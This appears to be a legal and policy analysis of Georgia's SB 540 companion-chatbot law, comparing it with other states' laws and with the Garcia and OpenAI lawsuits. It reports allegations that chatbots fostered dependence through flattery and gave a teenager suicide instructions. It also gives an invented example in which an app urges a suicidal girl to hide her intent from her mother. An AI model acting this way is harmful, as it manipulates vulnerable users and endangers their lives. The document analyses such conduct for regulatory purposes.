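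An old Georgia statute, section 51-1-6, seems to apply. When the law requires someone to act for another's benefit or to refrain from something that may injure them, the section lets a person injured by a breach recover damages "although no cause of action is given in express terms" (Omnilex, *Title 51 — Torts*). Section 51-1-8 adds that statutes can create private duties and that a person harmed by a violation may sue.

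Lawyers for a family would argue that SB 540 is such a law because it requires operators to maintain a crisis protocol and take measures against statements that encourage self-harm, for the benefit of people in danger. The 2010 statute cites sections 51-1-6 and 51-1-8 as legal theories that remain available.

An operator's lawyers would reply that these general provisions don't turn every statute into a basis for damages, and could cite two Georgia Supreme Court decisions. In *Reilly v. Alcan Aluminum Corp* (2000), the court held that sections 51-1-6 and 51-1-8 didn't create a civil action for age discrimination based on statutes that prohibit it. SGR Law's *Georgia Does Not Recognize a Private Right of Action* (2013) describes the second decision, *Wells Fargo Bank v. Jenkins* (2013), in which a bank customer relied on a federal statute declaring it the policy of Congress that banks protect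 customers' privacy. The court held that the customer couldn't base a Georgia tort claim on that declaration.

The operator could add that SB 540 assigns enforcement to the Attorney General and even lets that office recover compensatory damages. On this view, the other-remedies clause preserves whatever remedies families already had but doesn't create a new one under SB 540.

The family's reading seems somewhat stronger. *Jenkins* concerned a statement of policy, whereas SB 540 imposes specific duties on certain companies. The claim in *Reilly* depended on a right against age discrimination that existed only by statute, while negligently causing a child's death was grounds for a lawsuit long before chatbot laws. But no Georgia court has ruled on SB 540, and none can rule on a breach of its duties until those duties take effect in July 2027.

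Winning this argument may help the family less than it hopes. Most of the rules about minors require "reasonable measures", so a jury would still have to decide what was reasonable, much as it would in an ordinary negligence case. The argument helps most with fixed duties, such as giving the hourly reminder or having a crisis protocol at all.

A family suing over a missing reminder would have difficulty proving causation. They would have to persuade a jury that their son would be alive if he had seen another notice that the chatbot wasn't human, and there is hardly any evidence that such notices prevent suicides. They would have a better case if the app lacked a crisis protocol, particularly if the boy said repeatedly that he wanted to die and the app never gave him a number to call for help.

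Suicide cases face a further obstacle because Georgia courts generally treat suicide as an unforeseeable act that breaks the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death, though there are exceptions. SB 540 could help families overcome this obstacle even if negligence per se fails, because a company that the law requires to detect suicidal users and respond to them can't easily claim that a suicide was unforeseeable.

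### The bill that would have made AI a product

Product liability would give families another way to sue. Under *strict liability*, a manufacturer can owe damages for a defective product even if it wasn't careless. Georgia's strict liability statute, section 51-1-11, applies to "personal property". That term plainly covers an appliance such as a toaster, but it is much less clear whether it covers a chatbot, which a company may offer as an online service and never sell.

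The Georgia General Assembly's *Senate Bill 488* (2026), by Ed Setzler, would have settled that question for children by treating a generative AI system as personal property in any strict-liability case over an injury to a minor. The family would still have had to prove that the system wasn't reasonably suited to its intended use when sold, and that this caused the injury. The bill would also have allowed claims against companies that sell AI systems made by others. It would have presumed that makers and sellers had a duty to warn of the risk, though they could have tried to rebut that presumption.

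SB 488 covered all generative AI, including ChatGPT, which made it broader than SB 540 in one important way. But it would have done nothing for injured adults. It also referred to a system's condition "when sold" without specifying whether a free app counts as sold, a large omission because most people use these products for free.

According to PRIA's *Torts; generative artificial intelligence systems shall constitute personal property* (2026), SB 488 reached the Senate on February 10, two weeks before the Georgia Senate announced it and before SB 540 arrived. Setzler said the bill was about "establishing clear responsibility, not stifling innovation". Citizen Portal's *Senate panel advances bill clarifying product-liability claims for AI harms to minors* (2026), another AI-generated summary of a meeting, reports that one senator asked in committee whether the bill would impose strict liability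 and bypass the usual findings about defects and causation. The bill's author replied that plaintiffs would still have to prove each element. The committee approved the bill 7–1.

The Senate tabled SB 488 on March 6, the same day it passed SB 540. SB 488 didn't pass before the session ended, so someone would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

Tabling SB 488 left open whether Georgia law treats chatbots as products. An AI company could argue that legislators wouldn't have needed the bill if the law already did. A family could answer that the bill's supporters described it as a clarification, and that courts usually give little weight to failed bills. Until a Georgia court or a new statute settles the question, a careful lawyer would plead both product liability and negligence, since negligence doesn't depend on whether a chatbot is a product.

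### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia's lawsuit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, was the first major test of these ideas. In October 2024 she sued Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, along with its founders and Google, in federal court in Florida. Her claims included wrongful death, negligence, defective design, failure to warn and deceptive trade practices.

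In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss most of the case. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Many claims about companion apps would count as design claims, since companies design the apps' memory and notifications and decide whether to include crisis referrals. Conway also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

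In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families. No jury decided whether the app had caused Setzer's death, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning. A Florida federal court's decision doesn't bind Georgia's courts, but a Georgia judge could find it persuasive.

According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), several states began investigating Character.AI after a 2024 wrongful-death suit, evidently Garcia's.

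### Families' lawsuits against OpenAI

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, as Bloomberg Government reported in *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). On November 6, the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center filed seven more cases in California. Some of the plaintiffs were families of people who died by suicide. Others said ChatGPT had caused delusions that led to involuntary commitment, debt or damage to their careers.

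One of the seven cases is about Amaurie Lacey, who died at 17. On Tech Justice Law's page *Lacey v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*, his father's lawyers allege that ChatGPT fostered an intense relationship with him, then gave him instructions for suicide. They blame features that remembered earlier conversations, mirrored emotions, and asked follow-up questions that prolonged use. These features resemble the three parts of SB 540's definition, though ChatGPT was a general-purpose assistant. The father's claims include wrongful death, defective design, failure to warn, negligence and breach of California's unfair competition law.

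None of these claims depends on a chatbot statute like Georgia's, so they are available whether or not the product counts as a companion. SB 540 probably doesn't cover ChatGPT, so these claims matter much more than the statute to a Georgia family harmed by ChatGPT.

In January 2026, the Superior Court of California (2026) heard a request to coordinate cases filed in several counties, including Los Angeles and San Diego. Coordination lets one judge manage the questions that the cases share, while each family keeps its own claim. The Lacey case joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco in February. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more cases in October and expected them to join the proceeding. One of them concerns the death of a 15-year-old (Tech Justice Law, 2026).

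If a California judge or jury decides that ChatGPT is a defective product, Georgia courts won't have to follow the decision, but Georgia lawyers will cite it. The cases may also bring out internal documents about what companies knew, which would help families everywhere.

### States sue OpenAI under older laws

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). The lawsuit's claims include deceptive trade practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation (PPC Land, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks*, 2026), the same maximum as in SB 540. OpenAI has fought to keep the case away from a state jury, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling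 to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*.

On October 14, eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The lawsuits are in separate state courts, but the states coordinated them, share lawyers and use long identical passages. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main allegation is a consumer protection claim that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it wasn't. The states also allege that OpenAI collected children's data without proper consent, and that it used flattery and imitated emotion to make people dependent.

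The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving AI, which has little to do with companionship. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) notes that all the incidents may date from before August, when OpenAI introduced its version for teenagers. That could weaken the case for an order changing the product now, but it wouldn't excuse earlier deception.

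Three more states followed within five weeks. Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over harmful advice and a chatbot it called addictive to children (Law360, *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*). California sued on November 16 (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). Oregon announced a $2.035 billion action the next day (Duncan, *AG Rayfield Launches “Keeping Kids Safe” Initiative, Takes Action Against OpenAI*, 2026). Georgia isn't among these twelve states.

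Idaho and Nebraska are especially relevant to Georgia because both had passed chatbot laws in 2026 based on the same model as Georgia's first draft, with the same start date of July 2027. Their attorneys general sued under existing statutes instead of waiting for those laws to take effect. Georgia's Attorney General could do the same under the state's Fair Business Practices Act, which prohibits deceptive practices towards consumers and doesn't depend on SB 540's definition of a companion chatbot. The act also lets injured consumers sue, which is another remedy that SB 540 doesn't affect.

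In a deception case, the state has to show that the company misled people. A company that promises nothing about its companion app's safety may be hard to sue for deception, however badly the app treats a 13-year-old. Under SB 540, the state only has to show that the operator failed to meet a duty set by the law.

### Is one office enough?

The table shows how SB 540 and older law would divide four invented cases.

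| What happened | Attorney General, under SB 540 | Injured person or family |
|---|---|---|
| A companion app skips its reminders and nobody is hurt | Injunction; penalty if knowing | No claim |
| A 14-year-old becomes dependent on a companion that pleads with her to stay, and is miserable but not physically hurt | Injunction; possibly damages; penalty if knowing | Difficult, because Georgia generally doesn't allow damages for distress from mere carelessness without a physical injury |
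| A companion app encourages a teenager's suicide | Same | Wrongful death claim, with causation the main dispute |
| ChatGPT does the same | Probably nothing | Same as for the companion app |

The first case is a good argument for public enforcement. Few people would hire a lawyer over a missing notice, but an official can act for 100,000 users at once and before anyone is hurt. If each user could instead claim up to $10,000 a day, a software bug that harmed no one might bankrupt a small company, and the company would have to settle even weak claims.

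A single office can also interpret vague terms consistently. Georgia's law has many broad, undefined terms, which the Attorney General can clarify in one document, whereas juries in different counties might interpret them differently. New York's law on companion chatbots and children, enacted in October 2026, has similar terms and will be enforced by the state's attorney general. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that its broad and undefined categories raise questions about "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

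The case against relying on the Attorney General is that enforcement then depends on one official's budget and priorities. SB 540 provides no money for enforcement. Finding violations takes staff who can run hundreds of test conversations and read a company's internal records, and the same office also handles gangs, Medicaid fraud and human trafficking. If an Attorney General decides that chatbots don't matter, parents can't enforce the reminders or the conduct rules instead. Some of the senators who first considered the bill worried about this.

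States can partly make up for limited resources by working together, as the eight that sued OpenAI did. In August 2026, Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen protections for children to settle claims by nearly every state. A single state probably would not have won as much. But only Georgia can enforce SB 540, so other states in a joint case would have to rely on similar laws of their own or on general consumer protection law.

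The history of these cases is another reason to keep private lawsuits alongside public ones. Families know what happened on a child's phone long before officials do. Garcia sued Character Technologies before several states began investigating it, and the Raines sued OpenAI nine months before Florida did.

Georgia's arrangement is therefore more defensible than it would be if the law had barred private lawsuits. Families keep their claims for the worst injuries, and the state handles breaches that caused no harm a court could measure. The arrangement is weakest in the table's second case, the unhappy 14-year-old, whose situation is close to what most worried the legislators. Her parents can complain to the Attorney General, but if the office doesn't act, they may have no practical way to hold the company responsible.

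Neither kind of lawsuit helps much against a company that can't pay. Character Technologies is in bankruptcy, and on October 14, 2026, 40 attorneys general filed a notice in that case asking that any sale of the business protect children and users' private conversations. If someone buys the app, an injunction against the new owner, possible from July 2027, may do more for children than a penalty the old owner couldn't pay.

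## Is Georgia's law stricter than other states' laws?

When Governor Kemp signed SB 540 in May 2026, it was stricter than most other states' chatbot laws and about as strict as Washington's. California's and New York's laws became stricter than Georgia's that autumn, with much tougher rules for users under 18. Georgia probably still has the largest penalties for a company that knowingly breaks the rules for many users over many days.

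### Were the lawyers right in May?

Two legal publications compared Georgia's law with other states' laws within days of the announcement. Riggall correctly called it stricter than "some of its peers". The law firm writing in the National Law Review went further, claiming that "even states with AI companion laws do not require as much". It named California, Maine, Utah and Washington as states with chatbot laws, but not New York or Oregon, whose definitions of a companion nearly match Georgia's.

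The claim was right about California at the time. SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires a notice that a chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person could otherwise be misled. An operator that knows a user is a minor must tell them they are talking to a chatbot and recommend a break every three hours, according to Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026). SB 243 doesn't prohibit chatbots from encouraging children to keep secrets or making them feel guilty for leaving. But it lets injured people sue, which Georgia's law doesn't.

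New York's first companion law, in force since November 2025, is also more lenient than Georgia's. It requires operators to detect signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and show regular notices during long sessions, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

Georgia's law is not stricter than Washington's House Bill 2225, which the governor signed on March 24, 2026. Hunton's *Washington State Enacts Law Regulating AI Companion Chatbots* (2026) describes hourly reminders for minors and a list of prohibited manipulative techniques, much like Georgia's. Washington's law also takes effect six months earlier. A violation counts as an unfair practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act, so users can sue for their losses (Mayer Brown, 2026), and a court may triple the damages. Georgia's law adds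 a fixed maximum penalty and requires age checks before explicit features. The two laws are otherwise so similar that Georgia's House, which also rewrote SB 540 in March, probably borrowed from Washington's bill.

Oregon's law is weaker than Georgia's on some points but stricter on rewards. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) requires break reminders for minors only every three hours and has no rule on secrecy or isolation. Georgia restricts "variable or unpredictable" rewards, so an app can give a 14-year-old ten coins every day for logging in. Oregon restricts any system of rewards meant to maximise the time a minor spends with the chatbot, "either on a variable schedule or otherwise", which could include the daily coins.

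Oregon also has a better rule for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The operator must use clinical best practices to decide in advance what the chatbot does next. Georgia requires "escalation procedures" but sets no standard for them.

Idaho's and Nebraska's laws, which are based on the model text that Google supported, cover more products than Georgia's but require much less. The Idaho Legislature's *Conversational AI Safety Act* sets a penalty of $1,000 per violation, up to $500,000 per operator or actual damages if those are greater.

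That spring, Whiteboard Advisors wrote that most comparable laws exempt chatbots inside larger platforms, while Georgia's doesn't. Idaho's and Nebraska's laws do have this exemption, but Oregon's doesn't, so Georgia isn't unusual in this respect.

### What California and New York added in the autumn

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 1119, officially named Adam's Law after Adam Raine, on September 10, 2026. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that even OpenAI supported it. The law uses SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, which depends on whether a chatbot can meet a person's social needs. The law can therefore cover a general-purpose assistant whose maker never meant it to be a friend, and Lecher names OpenAI among the companies that could be liable.

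GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), a legislative tracker's copy of the text, shows how different the approach is from Georgia's. Before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, an operator must assess the risks to children in writing and take measures to reduce them. If it admits children, it must also start their accounts with these settings:

- no memory of earlier conversations (with some flexibility for those aged 16 and 17);
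- no push notifications;
- sessions of at most an hour; and
- at most two hours of chat a day.

Only a parent can change the settings. Georgia's law, by contrast, lets an operator give its account tools only to the minor and doesn't require any safety setting to be on by default.

These defaults may be more effective than a longer list of banned phrases because they are easier to verify. To enforce Georgia's rule against prompting a child to return for emotional support, the Attorney General has to collect messages and judge the purpose of each one. In California, an investigator can open a child's account and check whether notifications are off.

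California also has a list of banned conduct, and it is broader than Georgia's in several places. Georgia's rule on excessive praise applies only if the praise is "designed to deepen emotional attachment or prolong use", while California's applies whenever flattery is out of proportion to the context. California restricts encouraging any reliance on a chatbot for emotional support, not just exclusive reliance, as Georgia does. California's operators must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it has emotions.

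Large operators will need an independent audit by January 1, 2029, and another every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from the audits until 2032, but they still have to do the risk assessments. The exemption probably covers most makers of dedicated companion apps, the products that did worst in the crisis tests, while Google and Meta will have to hire auditors.

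SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties toward minors, but most of the replacement duties don't begin until July 1, 2027. A California law normally takes effect on January 1 of the following year, so for the first six months of 2027, operators in California may have no duty under either law to remind a child to take a break. Legislators probably didn't intend this gap, and a short bill could fix it.

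One of several related bills Newsom signed puts a four-year moratorium on chatbot toys for children under 16, according to DanvilleSanRamon, a local news site. Georgia has no comparable moratorium, so a company could sell a talking doll that meets SB 540's definition as long as the doll follows the law's rules.

New York's limits on what a chatbot may do are stricter than Georgia's. On October 28, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's second chatbot law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which prohibits 12 kinds of "unsafe AI companion features" for minors. The law covers nearly any chatbot that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT, not only companion chatbots. Customer service and technical help chatbots are exempt only if they cannot discuss anything else.

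Some of the 12 categories, such as encouraging secrecy, match Georgia's. Others would restrict ordinary conversation. A chatbot may not give a minor personal opinions, flatter them or imply that it has any personal or professional relationship with them. It also may not use information about the minor's health or personal matters from an earlier session. Read literally, this last rule would stop a general-purpose chatbot from remembering that a student has dyslexia and adjusting its explanations.

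An even stricter first version, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), from January, would have prohibited a chatbot from calling itself "I" when talking with a minor. Legislators dropped that rule, and the text may change again. According to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026), the governor can use chapter amendments, which are follow-up bills that revise a law after its passage.

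According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the main legal difference is that earlier companion laws mostly require reasonable measures to reduce a risk, whereas New York's law prohibits the features outright. Its definition covers features that generate such output "at any point" in an interaction, which weakens the argument that one stray reply from a language model isn't a "design feature". An operator in New York therefore has much less room than one in Georgia to excuse a bad reply by pointing to a good filter.

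The table compares the laws as they should stand in July 2027, counting each state's older and newer laws together.

| | Georgia | California | New York | Washington | Oregon | Idaho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Chatbots designed to simulate a relationship | Chatbots capable of meeting social needs | Nearly all chatbots for minors; companions for adults | Chatbots that sustain a relationship | Nearly the same as Georgia | Services that mainly simulate conversation |
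| Reminders | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | If users could be misled; "periodically" for minors | Every 3 hours | Every 3 hours; hourly for minors | If users could be misled; every 3 hours for minors | For minors, a permanent disclaimer or every 3 hours |
| Conduct restricted with minors | Sex, romance, secrecy, isolation, guilt, techniques for prolonging use | Sex, romance, claims of emotion, flattery, emotional reliance and others | 12 categories, including opinions and any simulated relationship | Sexual content, manipulative techniques | Sex, romance, guilt, rewards, false claims about itself | Sexual content, rewards meant to increase use |
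| Crisis duties | Protocol with escalation; yearly count | Protocol; parent notice or helpline connection if a child is in imminent danger | Protocol | Protocol; public reporting | Protocol using clinical best practices; yearly count | Protocol |
| Age assurance | Before explicit features | Age signal from the device or app store, or child protections for everyone | Before any prohibited feature | No general check | No general check | No general check |
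| Audits or risk assessments | Neither | Both | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Who may sue | Attorney General | Public prosecutors; injured users, children and parents | Attorney General | Attorney General; injured users | Injured users | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty or damages | $10,000 per user per day, if knowing | $15,000 per child for each intentional violation; $5,000 if negligent | $25,000 per violation | Actual damages, possibly tripled | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | $500,000, or actual damages if greater |
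| Start | July 1, 2027 | January 2026; most new duties July 1, 2027 | November 2025; new law January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | July 1, 2027 |

Nebraska's bill had nearly the same text as Idaho's when its sponsor introduced it, with the same penalties and start date.

### One teenager in three states

The most important differences are how a company learns a user's age, what it must do in a crisis and who can sue it. Suppose that in August 2027, 15-year-old Ella signs up for Maya, the small company's companion app, and says she is 19. She talks to it about ninth grade for three weeks. One night she writes that she is going to kill herself. Maya replies, "Don't tell your mum, she'll only panic. I'll stay up with you," and gives no crisis number. Ella seriously injures herself but survives.

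If Ella lives in Georgia, the company can accept the birth date she gives at sign-up, unless Maya has features that may generate explicit content. Ella starts with an adult account, with memory and notifications on and no time limit.

In California, the company has to request Ella's age bracket from her phone's operating system or app store. If her mother set up the phone with the right age, the company learns that Ella is under 18, whatever age she typed into the app. Maya's memory and notifications are then turned off, and Ella can chat for at most two hours a day. If the phone also has the wrong age, the company may treat her as an adult.

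In New York, the company can take a user's word that they are a minor, but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one real method of checking age or remove the prohibited features for everyone. If the check works, Ella can still talk to a chatbot, but not to one that acts as her friend.

Maya's reply could break the rules in all three states. In Georgia, the company should have realised after three weeks that Ella was a minor, so it had to take reasonable measures to prevent replies that encourage secrecy. The missing crisis number also suggests that the company's protocol was defective, which would be a violation even if Ella were an adult. But Georgia's law doesn't require anyone to tell her mother.

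In California, an operator that determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger will have to either notify a parent whose account is connected to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis helpline. A company can therefore always choose the helpline, although Lecher reported that operators will have to alert parents when they detect a threat of self-harm. The duty to tell a parent becomes stricter only if the operator learns that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. It must then notify a parent, if practicable and if it hasn't already done so, and keep the relevant conversations for at least three years.

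The outcome of a lawsuit could depend on those saved conversations. Ella's mother can sue under California's statute for actual damages and her lawyer's fees, but she has to prove that the violation harmed her daughter. A public prosecutor can separately seek up to $5,000 for each violation, even if the company was only negligent.

In Georgia, only the Attorney General can enforce SB 540, so her mother would have to sue on an ordinary claim such as negligence. The company would owe a civil penalty only if it knowingly violated the law.

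New York also leaves enforcement to its attorney general, who can seek up to $25,000 per violation, damages, the company's profits and the destruction of algorithms trained on unlawfully obtained data. The January version of the bill would have let Ella's mother sue. If a chatbot had encouraged a user to self-harm, that version would also have presumed that the chatbot contributed to the self-harm unless the company proved otherwise. Causation is usually the hardest part of such a case, so families lost a major advantage when legislators removed this presumption.

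Ella is probably safest in New York if the age check works, and her family has the best legal position in California. LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill* reports that Alex Bores, the state assemblymember who carried New York's bill, called it "the strongest law in the country" on this subject. His description is fair as far as the law's prohibitions go. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that California's and New York's laws were the most comprehensive so far. Georgia's law now belongs in a second group with Washington's and Oregon's.

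### Where Georgia is still stricter

Georgia's penalties grow faster than any other state's because its law counts each day separately. If a company deliberately switches off a required safeguard for 500 children who each use the app on 12 days, Georgia's maximum penalty is $60 million. California's maximum is $15,000 per affected child for each intentional violation, or $7.5 million if a court treats the whole lapse as one violation per child. It would be $90 million if each day counted separately, but California's law doesn't say to count that way. At one violation per child, New York's maximum would be $12.5 million. Idaho's would be $500,000 unless the children's actual damages were higher.

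The order changes if the company was only careless, because Georgia can then seek no civil penalty, while California can still seek $2.5 million. Carelessness is probably more common, since few companies will deliberately switch off a legally required safeguard and leave a record of it.

Georgia also protects adults better than California in some ways. The autumn laws focused on children and barely changed the rules for adults. A 40-year-old in Georgia must get a reminder every three hours, even if nobody could mistake the chatbot for a person, while the same user in California may never see one. This difference shouldn't count for much, because the evidence that reminders help adults is weak. Georgia's requirement to escalate repeated signs of crisis, which also covers adults, is more valuable.

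A few of Georgia's rules for minors have no exact match in California. SB 540 restricts giving children unpredictable rewards and encouraging them to withdraw from other people. It also restricts any encouragement to keep secrets from a trusted adult, while California's closest rules cover encouraging children to hide their use of the app or to keep health or safety concerns to themselves. If a chatbot told a 13-year-old to hide a new friendship from her parents, it would be easier to bring a case in Georgia than in California.

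Georgia's late start is less of a weakness than it seemed in May, because most of California's new duties begin on the same day. But teenagers in Washington, Oregon and New York will have had similar or stronger protections for six months by then.

### Will companies build one product for the whole country?

Complying with one state's law isn't enough to comply with the others. Morgan Lewis warns companies that follow California's SB 243 not to assume they also meet Washington's and Oregon's rules. By July 2026, 12 states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot law, according to LaCasse.

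A company can meet many of the duties everywhere by following the strictest version. Its app could remind all minors every hour, which satisfies Georgia and Washington and doesn't conflict with Oregon's law. It could also use Oregon's clinical standard for its crisis protocol and turn off rewards for minors. The same records can supply the yearly counts of crisis referrals for Georgia and Oregon. These steps are not very expensive, and one version of the app is easier to test than six.

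Private lawsuits also push companies toward the strictest version. If 2,000 teenagers in Oregon each lost $5 because an app pressured them with a prohibited system of rewards, their losses would total $10,000, but at $1,000 for one violation each, the company could owe $2 million plus legal fees. Miller Nash's *Oregon's New AI Companion Law* points out that Oregon's law gives the state's attorney general no role, the opposite of Georgia's choice.

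Baker Botts' *Oregon SB 1546* (2026) argues that when "any user can sue for statutory damages", companies have to "prevent or pay". This is slightly overstated, since a user can sue only after losing money or property or suffering some other real injury. Still, a company that designs its app around the risk of lawsuits will probably focus more on Oregon than on Georgia, even though Georgia has more than twice as many people.

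New York is the hardest state to fit into a national product because its law restricts companions from expressing affection, giving opinions or remembering earlier conversations with minors, and those features are central to a companion. An operator could remove them for minors everywhere, exclude minors everywhere, or do either only in New York. The last option is legally possible because New York's law doesn't apply when the user is physically outside the state. The operator would then need to know where its users are, and a teenager could evade the restriction with software that disguises their location.

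In some cases, following one state's strictest rule could cause trouble in another. Georgia requires escalation for repeated signs of crisis, and a good detector uses what a teenager wrote last week. New York prohibits using information about a minor's mental health from any previous session and, unlike California's rule on memory, has no safety exception. An operator might therefore need to switch off part of its crisis detection for minors in New York, which is surely the opposite of what legislators wanted. New York's attorney general can make rules under the law and could resolve the conflict before a company has to choose.

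Companies' statements suggest they expect state laws to affect their products nationally, though they have given few details. CCIA (2026), a trade association, wrote in a letter opposing New York's bill that state rules on digital services "can have a significant, nationwide impact" on its members. CCIA has reason to emphasise the bill's reach, but the point is plausible. OpenAI said California's law "pairs strong protections with continued access to useful AI tools", and it already has a separate version of ChatGPT for teenagers in which it can apply stricter rules.

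Companies will most likely offer minors one national version that follows California's settings and the conduct rules of Washington, Oregon and Georgia, with companion features missing or blocked for minors in New York. Small companies may find it cheaper to exclude minors, because California's law exempts operators from most of the new duties if they check ages and don't admit children. If this is right, SB 540 will have less influence on what a teenager in Atlanta sees than the laws of two other states.

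State Representative Lisa Callan, who sponsored Washington's law, would have preferred a national standard "so we have consistency across the nation", but said "we can't wait", as quoted in PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

### Early results from laws already in force

Only the older laws in New York and California have been in force long enough to have had an effect, and there is little direct evidence that they have. Operators' first yearly reports to California on crisis referrals are due in July 2027. According to Levy, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026 relied on consumer protection law, so those cases won't directly settle how courts read the new chatbot statutes.

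The best indirect evidence suggests that at least some operators had done the minimum or less to comply with California's and New York's laws. By May 2026, when researchers in Singapore began the tests in which companion apps rarely referred users to crisis services, California's SB 243 had required a crisis protocol for four months and New York's law for about six. Operators might protect users in California better than users elsewhere, but a company that had built a working crisis detector for California would have little reason to turn it off abroad.

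California's legislators voted to replace SB 243's rules for minors eight months after those rules took effect, before official results were available. They kept the law's crisis protocol.

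## Could the courts or Congress stop the law?

A court could block some of SB 540's rules for minors on free-speech grounds, but it probably won't block the whole law. The limit on "excessive praise" is the rule most vulnerable to a challenge, and the crisis protocol is among the least vulnerable. Congress could override all of SB 540, although the federal proposals with the clearest terms would leave most of it in place.

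### Is a chatbot's output protected speech?

The First Amendment limits the power of states, as well as Congress, to restrict speech. A chatbot has no constitutional rights, so a company that challenges SB 540 has to show that the law restricts what people may say or hear.

The company could claim the chatbot's replies as its own speech. Its employees write Maya's persona, choose the examples that shape her replies and decide what the filters block. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court held that video games are protected speech, even though the player helps decide what happens. But people write most of what game characters say. Nobody at Maya's company wrote "Don't tell your mum" or wanted to convey it, and the company would probably say so if Ella's family sued for negligence. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett suggested that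 a social network's decisions about which posts to show may get less protection if its owners leave them to an AI.

Users' rights are a firmer basis for a challenge. People have a right to receive speech as well as to speak, and a 17-year-old who writes a story with a chatbot is speaking, whether or not a court counts the chatbot's part as speech.

Early in Megan Garcia's case, the judge declined to treat Character.AI's output as protected speech. A higher court is unlikely to hold that chatbot text is never protected, because a state could then ban chatbots from criticising its governor. Courts will more likely give the output some protection and argue about how much.

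This could be awkward, because an "I miss you" notification that an employee wrote is both the easiest violation for an operator to prevent and the clearest case of human speech.

### How closely would a court examine the law?

Courts apply different tests to different kinds of law, and the choice of test often decides the case.

| Test | When it usually applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
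| Strict scrutiny | The law restricts speech because of its content | A compelling interest, and no less restrictive way to serve it |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law burdens speech without targeting its content | An important interest, and not much more burden than necessary |
| Review of factual disclosures | The law makes a company state plain facts about its product | A legitimate interest, and no undue burden |
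| Rational basis | The law doesn't restrict speech | A reasonable link to a legitimate aim |

Georgia would prefer to defend SB 540 as a law on product design. That description fits the provisions on account tools, crisis protocols and random prizes well, because an investigator can check for these without judging the ideas in a conversation. It fits the rules on secrecy, romance and praise much less well, because an investigator would have to read what a chatbot generated to tell whether it broke them. A court would probably call those rules content-based and apply strict scrutiny, which few laws survive.

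The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Georgia, has recently been sympathetic to states. In November 2025 it let Florida enforce a law restricting children's social media accounts while an appeal continued. Judge Elizabeth Branch called the law "targeted" in her order in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Uthmeier* (2025). The majority found the law content-neutral and said its limited restrictions "likely satisfy the intermediate scrutiny test", as PYMNTS reported. The court has since reversed the injunction against the law, according to Law360's *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*.

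The judges were divided in the November ruling. AEI, a think tank, attributed the split to disagreements over which level of scrutiny to use and how broadly earlier Supreme Court cases apply. Florida's law is also easier to defend as content-neutral than much of Georgia's. Florida restricts who may hold an account on certain platforms, while SB 540 lets a 14-year-old use a companion app but regulates what the app may tell her.

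### Are the reminders compelled speech?

The First Amendment also protects a right not to speak, so a law that makes a company display a message needs a justification. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Giants Brace for Regulatory Impact as CA Passes New AI Laws* predicted such challenges to the similar reminders in California's SB 243. It said the cases would probably depend on whether the notices are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial", and whether they serve a legitimate interest without an undue burden.

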